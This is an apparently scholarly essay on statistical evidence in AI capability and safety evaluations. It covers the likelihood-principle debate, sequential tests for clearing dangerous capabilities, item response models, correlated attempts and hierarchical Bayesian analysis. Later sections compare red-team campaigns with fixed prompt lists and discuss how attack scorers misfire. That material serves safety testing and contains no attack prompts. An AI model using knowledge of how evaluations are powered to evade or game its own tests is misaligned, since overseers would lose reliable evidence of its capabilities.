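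Evans argues that Birnbaum left this step out of the theorem's statement. Once it is included, sufficiency becomes irrelevant, and the result depends on a known flaw in the general form of conditionality. An experiment can have several ancillary statistics (statistics whose distribution is the same under every hypothesis), and a frequentist can get different answers by conditioning on different ones. Evans therefore calls the theorem "almost vacuous".

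Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, reply that the proof is correct and its consequences still stand. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026), in *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, have since checked a finite version in Lean, a computer system for verifying proofs. They find, much as Evans did, that the argument amounts to passing equality of evidence along chains of results related by conditionality. The remaining disagreement is about whether this chaining is justified. If each link means that two results are the same evidence, the chaining is hard to reject, because sameness is transitive. But someone who sees conditionality only as advice about how to analyse a particular experiment has no reason to accept it.

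In *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (2014), Mayo gives the most widely discussed version of this criticism, objecting that Birnbaum's premises conflict. A frequentist who merges the two outcomes of the mixed experiment has to average over both designs, which gives a p-value of .053. Conditioning on the design that the coin picked gives .073 or .033. On Mayo's reading, Birnbaum's argument requires the frequentist to do both.

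*Statistical Science* published Mayo's paper with comments from other statisticians. Philip Dawid, in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014), replied that Mayo was attacking a straw man, because Birnbaum's conditionality principle is a claim of equivalence, not an instruction to condition. Gandenberger makes the same point about both of Birnbaum's premises, which state that certain results are equivalent but do not require anyone to compute a p-value in a particular way.

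Dawid and Gandenberger are right about the logic. The premises can't contradict each other, because Bayesian updating satisfies both. But Mayo shows that someone who thinks evidence depends on error rates can't accept both in the form Birnbaum needs. Gandenberger agrees, and says the whole point of the proof is to show this incompatibility. In his 2014 comment on Mayo's paper, Evans accepts her reasoning but doubts that either her criticism or his own earlier work completely disposes of the theorem.

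*Strong Likelihood Principle* (2026) objects to comparing the two experiments at all. It treats a likelihood as a function of probability distributions, with parameter values only as labels. "A 20% rate" would then label one distribution in the fixed test and a different one in the colleague's, so only results from the same family of distributions would be comparable. This is hard to accept in the evaluators' case, because both are asking about the same AI model's success rate, and that rate determines the probabilities in both tests.

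### Evidence as whatever moves every permissible prior

Mayo-Wilson and Saraf defend what they call robust Bayesianism, the view that an observation is evidence for a hypothesis over a rival if it makes everyone with permissible prior beliefs more confident in the hypothesis relative to the rival. Which priors are permissible depends on the context. In a courtroom, for example, the rules may require a high prior probability of innocence. If every prior is permissible, the view agrees with the likelihood principle and with both laws of likelihood.

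The choice of permissible priors can matter a great deal for composite hypotheses. Anyone with a fairly moderate prior should take eight heads in ten tosses as evidence that a coin is biased towards heads. But suppose someone is almost certain that the coin nearly always lands heads, and gives "not biased towards heads" a probability of about one in 18 quadrillion. The two tails surprise her more than the eight heads do, so the result roughly doubles that probability. If her prior is permissible, the tosses aren't evidence of a bias towards heads in the robust Bayesian sense.

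Restricting the priors usually doesn't change which observations are equivalent. When the hypotheses are discrete, one permitted prior that gives every hypothesis positive probability is enough to test whether two observations are equivalent.

Mayo-Wilson and Saraf then drop the assumption that people can assign numbers to likelihoods. When Galileo saw four objects moving with Jupiter in 1610, he could reasonably judge that observation more probable if they orbited the planet than if they didn't. But he had no way to estimate either probability, because he couldn't observe universes in which the other hypothesis was true.

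Much of the theory still holds if we can only compare probabilities, without assigning them numbers. An observation still favours one simple hypothesis over another exactly when it is more probable under the first. The likelihood principle has a comparative version that uses sufficient statistics in mixed experiments instead of a numerical constant. Stopping rules that depend only on the recorded data also remain irrelevant, so a critic can't make them matter just by refusing to assign numerical probabilities.

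The strong law of likelihood doesn't survive, because knowing the order of the likelihoods isn't enough to compare their ratios. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf show this with two experiments, each using an urn of unknown type with 200 balls:

| | Red, type 1 | Red, type 2 | White, type 1 | White, type 2 | Ball that supports type 1 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 2 | 20 | 1 | 9 | White (1/9 against 1/10) |
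| Second experiment | 2 | 20 | 1 | 11 | Red (1/10 against 1/11) |

The four probabilities have the same order in both experiments, but the ball that gives more support to type 1 changes. Someone who can only compare probabilities, without knowing their values, can still detect this if half the balls in every urn are cobalt. Drawing a red ball and then, after putting it back, a cobalt one is half as probable as drawing a red ball, whatever the urn's type, so it is the same evidence about the type. If the urn is of type 1, this sequence is as probable as drawing a white ball. If the urn is of type 2, it is more probable than drawing a white ball in the first experiment and less probable in the second. The cobalt balls therefore help to show whether red or white gives more support to type 1. Royall considered it a virtue of the law of likelihood that unobserved outcomes don't matter, but they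 can matter when probabilities can only be compared.

Knowing which hypothesis has the higher prior and which has the higher likelihood doesn't always determine the posterior. Suppose someone thinks hypothesis A is slightly less probable than B, at 49% to 51%, and then observes something that has a probability of 99% under A and 1% under B. Her probability for A rises to 99%. If her prior for A were instead 1%, and the observation had a probability of 51% under A and 49% under B, her probability for A would stay at about 1%. In both cases, A has the lower prior and the higher likelihood.

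Some of the comparative results rest on assumptions that Mayo-Wilson and Saraf conjecture but haven't proved, including that any two experiments have a mixture that gives each an equal chance. These results also require priors that don't depend on the experiment, which excludes Jeffreys' formula for choosing priors.

### Error rates and equal posteriors

A frequentist can agree that every Bayesian would treat the two evaluators' results alike and still have good reason to treat them differently. In the 1930s, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson presented statistical tests as decision rules, justified by how often they lead to mistakes in the long run. Two procedures can have different error rates even when their results lead to the same posterior.

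Suppose a company's evaluators test each model until its third success, and the company clears the model if that takes at least twelve attempts. This policy will wrongly clear 3.3% of the models whose true success rate is 50%. If the evaluators instead always make twelve attempts and the company clears models with three successes or fewer, it will wrongly clear 7.3% of them. Three successes in exactly twelve attempts give the same posterior under both policies. But only the first policy meets a promise to clear no more than 5% of such models, and a regulator can check that promise without agreeing with anyone about priors.

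A Bayesian may reply that the company should care about the model it has just tested, not about its record over many models. Someone who trusts her prior can use the posterior to judge that model. But a regulator who approves a testing policy before seeing any results needs to know how often the company will clear models with a 50% rate, and she can't get that from the posterior. Mayo goes further and holds that error rates are relevant to the evidence itself.

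In *Evidential Meaning and Methods of Inference*, a 2012 guest post on Mayo's blog, Gandenberger accepts Birnbaum's proof but not the conclusion that people should give up frequentist methods. That conclusion also requires a norm that methods should never treat equivalent evidence differently unless the priors or utilities differ. He doubts that intuition alone can justify this norm and thinks the norm has to help people achieve their aims. In the search for the Higgs boson, he sees no reasonable basis for choosing a prior and considers a frequentist test the better tool. But he says frequentists who accept the proof must stop claiming that their methods respect equivalence of evidence, a concession Mayo refuses to make.

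The likelihood principle also assumes that the statistical model is correct. In a comment on the post, Christian Hennig points out that a sufficient statistic discards the information that would show whether the model is wrong. Suppose one log of twelve attempts has successes on attempts two, seven and twelve, and another has them on the last three. The logs are equivalent if the attempts are independent, but the second should make an evaluator suspect that the AI model is learning. A Bayesian can add learning to her hypothesis space, but only if she thinks of it, and the count of successes would give her no reason to.

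## Capability tests in which different results are exactly equivalent

Evaluators can rule out learning by restoring the test network and clearing the model's notes before every attempt, so that the count of successes is again a sufficient statistic for the success rate *p*.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), a study of the value of drawing many answers from a language model, gets the same result from a weaker assumption, exchangeability. Attempts at a task are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint probability unchanged, so only the number of successes matters. By de Finetti's theorem, an exchangeable series that could continue indefinitely behaves as if someone had drawn a success rate at random and then run independent attempts at that rate.

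The same reasoning covers graded results. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) computes posteriors from the number of answers in each grade. For pass or fail with a uniform prior, the posterior mean success rate is (successes + 1)/(attempts + 2), which gives 29% for three successes in twelve attempts. With this method, testers can also add attempts until the posterior interval is narrow enough. Because that stopping rule uses only recorded results, it does not change the posterior for a given set of results.

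Ten failures and fifty failures justify different updates when the success rate *p* can take any value. Their likelihoods are (1 − *p*)¹⁰ and (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. The ratio of the second to the first is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰, which is 1 when *p* is zero, 0.67 when it is 1% and 0.015 when it is 10%. With a uniform prior, the probability that *p* is below 5% is 43% after ten failures and 93% after fifty. The two results are equivalent if the model either always or never completes the task, because a single failure then shows that it never does.

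A harmful output can also count in a model's favour if it is the only one in enough attempts, because more than one would be expected at a higher rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* finds the number of attempts at which a single harmful output favours neither of two rates. Between rates of 1% and 10%, one in 25 attempts is almost exactly neutral, and one in 50 favours the lower rate by a factor of 11. But even one harmful output rules out a rate of zero, whereas no number of failed attempts can rule out every small positive rate.

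### Fixed-length and sequential tests

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi call a capability absent if its success rate is below a safety threshold *p*₀. They derive exact tests for when a given number of successes in independent attempts justifies that conclusion.

Suppose the threshold is a 10% success rate and an evaluator wants to wrongly clear at most 5% of models at that rate. A plan that allows no successes then needs at least 29 attempts, since 0.9²⁹ is 4.7%. With a 1% threshold, it needs 299. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered for the policy claims that accompanied them.

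An evaluator could instead plan 46 attempts and allow one success, which has an error rate of 4.8%. But she can't start with the 29-attempt plan and switch to the longer one if the model succeeds once, because that procedure clears 7.2% of models at the threshold, even though each plan alone has an error rate below 5%. To address this problem of optional stopping, Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, propose estimating, after each observation, how likely the planned fixed-length test is to reject the null, assuming that the null holds for the remaining data. The evaluator stops once that probability is high enough.

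Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which tracks the likelihood ratio between two success rates and stops when it reaches an upper or lower limit. To compare 1% with 10%, the evaluator starts the ratio at 1, multiplies it by 1.1 after each failure and divides it by 10 after each success. She declares the capability absent if the ratio reaches 20, and stops without declaring it absent if the ratio falls to 1/20.

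| Design (illustrative) | Clears a model with a 1% rate | Clears a model with a 10% rate | Average attempts at a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 attempts, at most two successes | 98% | 4.9% | 61 |
| Sequential test with limits of 20 and 1/20 | 98% | 4.7% | 41 |

The sequential test is about as reliable and takes a third fewer attempts on average. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average reductions of up to 40% when the capability is absent.

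If the model never succeeds, this sequential test ends after 32 attempts. Suppose a colleague had instead planned exactly 32 attempts and would clear the model only if all of them failed. If the model's true success rate is 10%, the colleague's test has a 3.4% chance of clearing it. The sequential test has a 4.7% chance because it can also clear a model that succeeds once or more. Yet after 32 failures, both tests give the same likelihood function, (1 − *p*)³², where *p* is the success rate. With a uniform prior, both researchers would therefore assign a 97% probability to a success rate below 10%.

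Testing several capabilities at once has a similar effect. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error among the tests to limit the chance of one or more false clearances. With five capabilities, each test may wrongly clear only 1% of models at the threshold, so an evaluator needs 44 failures in a row instead of 29. A Bayesian who thinks the five success rates are unrelated doesn't need this correction.

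### The Rasch model

Most evaluations contain many tasks, and some are harder than others. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, handles this by giving each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, published by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch in 1960. Write *θ* for the AI model's ability and *b*ᵢ for the difficulty of task *i*. The odds of passing are $e^{\theta - b_i}$, so the probability of passing is

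$$P(\text{pass task } i \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta - b_i}}{1 + e^{\theta - b_i}}.$$

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty passes half the time. Now let *x*ᵢ be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and let *s* be the total score. If the results are independent given the ability, the probability of a whole pattern of passes and failures is the product over tasks, which separates into two parts:

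$$P(x \mid \theta) = \prod_i \frac{e^{x_i(\theta - b_i)}}{1 + e^{\theta - b_i}} = \underbrace{e^{-\sum_i x_i b_i}}_{\text{which tasks it passed}} \times \underbrace{\frac{e^{\theta s}}{\prod_i \left(1 + e^{\theta - b_i}\right)}}_{\text{score and ability}}.$$

The ability appears only in the second part, which depends on the results only through the score. If two patterns *x* and *y* on the same tasks have the same score, the second part cancels when we divide one probability by the other:

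$$\frac{P(x \mid \theta)}{P(y \mid \theta)} = e^{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)\,b_i}.$$

With known difficulties, this is a constant, so the patterns have proportional likelihoods.

Take two tasks with difficulties 0 and 2. Passing only the easier task is *e*², or 7.39, times as probable as passing only the harder one, whatever the model's ability:

| Ability | Passes only the easier task | Passes only the harder task | Quotient | Quotient if the harder task discriminates twice as sharply |
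|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.440 | 0.060 | 7.39 | 54.6 |
| 1 | 0.534 | 0.072 | 7.39 | 20.1 |
| 3 | 0.256 | 0.035 | 7.39 | 2.7 |

Under the Rasch model, passing only the harder of two tasks is the same evidence of ability as passing only the easier one, because the extra credit for passing the harder task is exactly offset by the extra penalty for failing the easier one. Passing only the harder task is less likely, however, so it can still cast doubt on the assumptions. If many models did this, an evaluator should suspect that she has the difficulties the wrong way round.

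*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the converse also holds. If the total score is sufficient for ability and the results are independent given ability, then moving a pass from one task to another, which leaves the score unchanged, must change the probability of the results by the same factor at every ability. That factor is the ratio of the odds of passing the two tasks, so the ratio must be constant across abilities for every pair of tasks, which is the Rasch model. Anyone who treats a benchmark's average score as a complete summary of ability is relying on that model.

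### When equal scores are not equivalent

In the last column of the table, the harder task has twice the discrimination, meaning that the log-odds of passing it rise twice as fast with ability. In the two-parameter model, the odds of passing are $e^{a_i(\theta - b_i)}$, where *a*ᵢ is the task's discrimination. The quotient now falls as ability rises, so a pass on the harder task is stronger evidence of high ability.

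The weighted score, the sum of the discriminations of the tasks passed, replaces the plain score as the sufficient statistic. If three tasks have known discriminations of 1, 1 and 2, passing only the first two is equivalent to passing only the third, although the plain scores differ.

When models can guess correctly, even this summary no longer captures all the evidence about ability. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fitted a four-parameter model to the results of 114 AI models on seven benchmarks. Its extra parameters are a floor, for models that guess correctly, and a ceiling, for able models that still miss the listed answer. They used it to find questions that stronger models fail more often than weaker ones, a sign that the answer key is wrong. "Passing" such a question is evidence of lower ability. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95%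 were mislabelled, judging by labels that another AI model compiled from several models' opinions.

Equal scores on different sets of tasks aren't equivalent either, because the denominator $\prod_i(1 + e^{\theta - b_i})$ no longer cancels. If a model passes one of two tasks, the likelihood ratio for an ability of 3 over an ability of 0 is about 7.8 times as large when the task difficulties are 2 and 4 as when they are 0 and 2.

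In an adaptive test, each model's next task depends on its earlier results. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) report in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that about ten tasks chosen this way can replace several complete safety benchmarks, at 97–99% lower cost. Two models may get different tasks, so their scores alone are not comparable. The rule for choosing tasks still cancels out of the Bayesian update, as a noninformative stopping rule does, provided it uses only recorded results.

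### Does the Rasch model fit AI results?

Several recent studies have tested whether tasks discriminate equally. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that the two-parameter model fitted better than the Rasch model on all 53 benchmark-language combinations it examined. By itself, this is weak evidence that tasks discriminate unequally, because the two-parameter model includes the Rasch model as a special case and so should fit the same data at least as well.

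*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) provides a better test because its criteria penalise extra parameters. The two-parameter model still scored best, with discriminations from 0.27 to 8.11. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks and rejected equal discrimination on every one, with discriminations varying roughly tenfold within each benchmark.

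The practical harm may be small if the aim is only to rank models. In the study of safety guardrails, the two methods' ability estimates had a correlation of 0.977. But a high correlation across many models doesn't make two particular patterns of results equivalent, and an evaluator deciding about one model needs to know what that model's results imply.

A single ability may also not be enough to explain models' results. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained only 47% of the variation in results across the eight benchmarks, while three explained 77%. They interpret the three factors as strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness and avoidance of contextual harm. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so refusing more could raise a model's score on one benchmark and lower it on another.

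*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies 1,348 language models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two models differed by only seven correct answers overall, but one did better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction. In another pair, which differed by 17 correct answers, one model did about 30 percentage points better on a set of questions when the correct option was A, and the other did about 35 points better when it was C.

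Luo and colleagues represent such differences by adding a term to the Rasch model. The term places AI models and questions on a map and lowers the odds of a correct answer as the distance between the AI model and the question grows. AI models with quite different strengths can then get equal scores. If the concern is whether an AI model can break into networks, the same total score may or may not be alarming, depending on which tasks the model passed.

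These studies mostly used public tests of reasoning, knowledge and refusal, not dangerous capability evaluations. They give little reason to assume that the Rasch model fits dangerous capability evaluations any better, so an evaluator who reports only a total score from one should show that the model fits it.

### Correlated attempts

Repeated attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together, because the model either can do the task or can't. If the attempts are exchangeable, the number of successes is still a sufficient statistic for that task. But counts from different tasks can't be added up as though every attempt had the same success rate.

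The usual measure of this dependence is the intraclass correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if attempts at the same task are no more alike than attempts at different tasks, and 1 if attempts at the same task always have the same result. Under a standard approximation, *n* attempts at one task carry as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent attempts. If *ρ* is above 0, this number approaches 1/*ρ* as *n* grows, so further attempts eventually add almost no information.

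Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of ten tasks and fails all hundred. The evaluator wants to know whether its average success rate across tasks of this kind is 1% or 10%. The answer depends heavily on *ρ*. (The middle row uses a beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. The numbers are illustrative.)

| Correlation between attempts at a task | Chance of 100 failures if the average rate is 1% | Chance if it is 10% | Ratio favouring 1% |
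|---|---|---|---|
| *ρ* = 0 | 0.37 | 0.00003 | 13,800 |
| *ρ* = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.049 | 15 |
| *ρ* = 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 2.6 |

If attempts at the same task are perfectly correlated, a hundred failures on ten tasks provide only as much evidence as ten independent failures. Every row uses the same observed record but different assumptions to compute the likelihood.

The value of *ρ* affects the strength of positive results even more. Suppose there are ten successes, either all on one task or one on each of ten tasks. If *ρ* is 0, the two records are equivalent, and each favours the 10% rate by a factor of about 1.9 million. If *ρ* is 0.5, ten successes on one task favour the 10% rate by a factor of only 1.1, while one success on each task favours it by a factor of more than 700 million. The evaluator therefore needs to report the count for every task as well as the total.

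The correlation varies with the kind of test. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) ran 16 AI models five times on 99 coding problems and fitted beta-binomial models to the results. Each AI model almost always solved or almost never solved most of the problems. Repetition helped more on *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether ten small or inexpensive models could rediscover 95 real software vulnerabilities. In 62% of the cases where a model found a vulnerability in at least one of four identical passes, it missed that vulnerability in at least one other pass. Each model found 12 to 20 more vulnerabilities in four passes than in one.

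Repeated grades of the same answer are also correlated, so each additional grade adds less information than an independent one would. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) asked language models to judge the same answer ten times and measured correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between the judgments. At those correlations, ten judgments provided as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

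Related questions can form clusters, such as several questions about one passage of text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that account for clusters. These treat a cluster as one observation if its scores are perfectly correlated, and as separate observations if they are uncorrelated. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) replies that such methods rely on the central limit theorem, which needs more data than many evaluations have. In its simulations, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster gave intervals with the right coverage across sample sizes.

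### Hierarchical models and HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute for data of this kind, describes evaluation results as a hierarchy, with repeated attempts inside tasks, tasks inside subdomains and subdomains inside domains such as coding or reasoning. Each level has its own parameters. The analyst estimates the domains together, assuming that their success rates, expressed as log-odds, come from a common normal distribution whose mean and spread are also estimated. With this method, called partial pooling, the estimate for a domain with little data moves towards the overall mean, while the estimate for a domain with plenty of data stays close to that domain's own average.

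In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an estimated success rate of 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers gives an overall rate of about 78%, mainly because the reasoning set is larger. HiBayES estimates overall performance as midway between the two domains, with a much wider interval.

Under partial pooling, two models with identical coding results can have different posteriors for coding if their reasoning results differ, because the reasoning results help to estimate the common distribution. Equivalence therefore has to hold between complete records, not just between the results for the capability being estimated.

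Analysts using the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* fit several models and compare how well each should predict new data, rather than assuming that one likelihood suits every test. On GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, agents solved many tasks either every time or never. According to the summary of *HiBayES*, a beta-binomial model fits these results better than a binomial model, which assumes that attempts at the same task are uncorrelated after accounting for the chosen predictors.

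In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek tested a combination of the Rasch and beta-binomial models on the mathematics benchmark AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon. Adding the beta-binomial part markedly improved the fit on both. It barely changed the ranking of the agents, but it showed that standard methods substantially understate the uncertainty. In a dangerous capability evaluation, understating the uncertainty is a more serious error than misranking the models, because the decision usually depends on whether one model has crossed a threshold.

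*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical Bayesian models with three simpler methods. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole clusters. The people who made the comparison also implemented the models in HiBayES, so an outside replication would be useful.

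The Rasch result above treated task difficulties as known, but in practice evaluators estimate them from other models' results, which makes them nuisance parameters. Suppose a familiar task has a known difficulty of 0, while a new task's difficulty is equally likely to be 0 or 4. Averaged over that uncertainty, passing only the familiar task is 2.9 times as probable as passing only the new one at an ability of 0, but 12.8 times as probable at an ability of 3. Because this ratio changes with ability, the two results are not equivalent. Averaging flattens the new task's success curve, so it behaves like a task with low discrimination.

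If the evaluator has identical, independent priors for both difficulties and no other data about the tasks, the two patterns are equally probable at every ability by symmetry, so they are equivalent again. Data from other models can also make the patterns approximately equivalent by making the difficulty estimates precise, but this takes many models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 192, compared with the thousands of people in a typical study of human exams. They split the models in half and fitted each half separately. On one benchmark, the 25 most discriminating questions in one half kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other. Adding priors for the question parameters raised this to 68%.

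Their method also gains no information from questions on which every model gets the same result, so they removed those questions. The hardest tasks in a dangerous capability evaluation may be of this kind. If no model has passed a task, the data put a lower limit on its difficulty but no upper limit, and an evaluator can't tell from the results how close the best model came.

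## Comparing results from different kinds of capability test

Most of the results compared so far were counts of passes and failures. Evaluators also have to weigh results that share no unit, such as a model's score on a virology quiz and an expert's failure to get dangerous advice from it. If there are only two simple hypotheses, two such results justify the same update whenever their likelihood ratios are equal.

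### One campaign and 4,391 prompts

Red-teamers attack a model to see whether they can make it produce harmful output. Some send it a fixed list of prompts, while others run a campaign in which an expert adapts each attempt to the model's last reply. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compares the two methods by how well each separates a dangerous model from an acceptably safe one. Bandana Kaur, who wrote this July 2026 preprint, works for a security company, but the algebra is simple enough to check easily.

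Let $q_1$ be the probability that one trial of a procedure elicits harm from a dangerous model, and $q_0$ the probability that it does so from a safe one. A trial that elicits nothing favours "safe" by a factor of $(1-q_0)/(1-q_1)$. Kaur expresses this factor in bits, where each bit doubles or halves the odds, and calls the result the procedure's discrimination per trial:

$$\kappa = \left|\log_2 \frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right|.$$

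If *n* independent trials all come up clean, they provide *n* times *κ* bits.

In Kaur's example, a campaign elicits harm from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign therefore favours "safe" by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9, or 3.17 bits. Each fixed prompt has a 0.1% chance of eliciting harm from a dangerous model and a 0.05% chance from a safe one. A clean reply therefore provides only 0.0007 bits of evidence, and it takes 4,391 clean replies to match one failed campaign.

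Suppose a regulator starts at even odds that a model is safe, and thinks releasing a dangerous model would be a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one. Before approving the model, she needs evidence that favors safety by a factor of 100. Three failed campaigns would be more than enough, with a combined factor of 729, whereas she would need 9,204 clean replies to the prompts.

The trials must be independent. A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the expert sends, because each prompt depends on the previous reply. A second trial must use a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

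The comparison also shows why a high success rate doesn't make an attack a good test. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) uses measurement theory from the social sciences to examine when attack success rates from different tests can be meaningfully compared. For Kaur's purpose, an evaluator needs to know the success rate against safe models as well as dangerous ones. If a campaign works on 90% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones, five failures provide 2.9 bits of evidence, less than one failure of the campaign that works on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones.

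Kaur's rates are only illustrative. An evaluator can estimate $q_1$ with a positive control, a model known to have the capability. Estimating $q_0$ is harder because it requires knowing how often the procedure would elicit harm from an acceptable model. Kaur suggests using an upper bound for $q_0$, which gives a lower bound on the discrimination.

The formula also covers only clean results. A campaign that works on half of dangerous models and 1% of safe ones gives about one bit of evidence for safety when it fails, but 5.6 bits of evidence for danger when it succeeds. An evaluator who chose tests by *κ* alone could therefore overlook a test that is very good at detecting danger when it succeeds.

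### An intermediate hypothesis

The match between the failed campaign and the 4,391 prompts depends on there being only two hypotheses, since adding a third can destroy an equivalence. In an illustrative case, the third is an intermediate model, from which the campaign elicits harm half the time and each prompt does so 0.075% of the time:

| Model | Campaign's rate | Rate per prompt | Likelihood of a failed campaign, relative to "safe" | Likelihood of 4,391 clean replies, relative to "safe" |
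|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10% | 0.05% | 1 | 1 |
| Intermediate | 50% | 0.075% | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Dangerous | 90% | 0.1% | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The two results still shift the odds of "dangerous" against "safe" by the same amount, but the clean replies are stronger evidence against "intermediate". With equal priors, the probability of "intermediate" is 33% after the failed campaign and 23% after the clean replies.

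The match would hold if the campaign elicited harm from intermediate models 70% of the time instead of 50%. To find out which rate is right, someone would have to run both procedures on the same models, including intermediate ones. Adjusting the length of the prompt list can match one likelihood ratio, but each additional hypothesis adds another ratio to match, with nothing left to adjust.

Sometimes no campaign could make the two updates match again. Suppose the evaluator adds a model that never produces harm in response to these prompts. It is certain to give 4,391 clean replies, while the safe model does so 11% of the time, so the clean list favours "never" over "safe" by a factor of nine. But the campaign fails against the safe model 90% of the time, so a failed campaign can favour any other hypothesis over "safe" by a factor of at most 1.11.

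The clean list should make the evaluator suspect that a hypothesis is missing. Its probability is 11% if the model is safe and 1.2% if the model is dangerous, so the list is surprising either way. A failed campaign, by contrast, is what she would expect from a safe model. The likelihood ratios don't show this difference because they compare the two hypotheses only with each other.

When clean results from two tests justify the same update, the tests' other outcomes need not. A successful campaign favours "dangerous" by a factor of 9. Six harmful replies among the 4,391 would favour it by a factor of about 7, and seven replies by about 14, so no number of harmful replies justifies the same update as a successful campaign.

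### The crossing rate

Kaur also compares two outcomes of the same test. Finding no harmful outputs is normally evidence of safety, and finding a harmful output is evidence against it. Which evidence is stronger depends on how rare the harm is.

Suppose the harm rate is *p* for a dangerous model and *rp* for a safe one, where *r* is less than one. Write *a* for (1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*). The likelihood ratio for "dangerous" against "safe" is $a^n$ if *n* prompts produce no harm and $a^{n-1}/r$ if they produce exactly one. The two results are equally strong in opposite directions when these ratios multiply to one. Solving for *p* gives approximately

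$$p^{\times} \approx \frac{\ln(1/r)}{2n(1-r)},$$

which Kaur calls the crossing rate. For 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, and a safe model with half the harm rate of a dangerous one, the crossing rate is 0.133%. Either result is then worth half a bit.

| Harm rate of the dangerous model | No harm in 520 prompts | One harm in 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.04 bits for "safe" | 0.96 bits for "dangerous" |
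| 0.1% | 0.38 bits for "safe" | 0.63 bits for "dangerous" |
| 0.133% | 0.50 bits for "safe" | 0.50 bits for "dangerous" |
| 0.2% | 0.75 bits for "safe" | 0.25 bits for "dangerous" |
| 0.267% | 1.00 bits for "safe" | 0 |
| 1% | 3.78 bits for "safe" | 2.77 bits for "safe" |

If harm is very rare, a test with no harmful outputs provides almost no evidence, because even the dangerous model would usually produce none. One harmful output then provides nearly one bit of evidence, because the dangerous model is twice as likely to produce it.

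Kaur emphasises that a clean sheet is stronger evidence than one observed harm above the crossing rate. At a 1% rate, for example, it carries 1.4 times as many bits. This is correct but easy to misread, because at that rate both results favour "safe", since a dangerous model would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts. Only between the crossing rate (0.133%) and twice that rate (0.267%) does one harmful output favour "dangerous" while the clean sheet is the stronger evidence. Evaluators seldom know harm rates so precisely.

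Two results can also be equally strong evidence but point in opposite directions. At the crossing rate, an evaluator who starts at even odds ends with a 41% probability of danger after no harmful outputs and 59% after one. If she runs the list twice on one model and gets each result once, she returns to even odds. A table that reported only "0.5 bits" for each result would omit the direction of the update.

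Kaur treats a reproduced failure separately when the question is whether a model can produce a certain harmful output at all. If a procedure has a false-positive probability of *ε*, Kaur gives a reproduced failure a likelihood ratio of 1/*ε* in favour of "can". This assumes that the procedure always succeeds against a capable model. *Agentic Security* (2026) uses the general ratio, which is the probability of a positive verdict when the attack has worked divided by the probability of a positive verdict when it has not. For a procedure that detects 30% of capable models and has a 5% false-positive rate, the general ratio is 6, while Kaur's formula gives 20.

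Most of the successes that an automated test reports can easily be false positives. *Agentic Security* describes a test that reported many successful attacks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. It estimates that common pattern-matching scorers flag about 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless replies, a likelihood ratio of 3. If 1% of attacks work, about 97% of the attacks such a scorer flags will be false alarms.

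### Benchmarks, agentic tasks and uplift trials

These examples all concern how readily a model produces harm. Other capability tests differ both in what they measure and in how precisely they measure it.

The most common kind of capability test measures a model's knowledge. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question-and-answer benchmarks made up around 40% of the biological-risk evaluations in Anthropic's model cards, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's.

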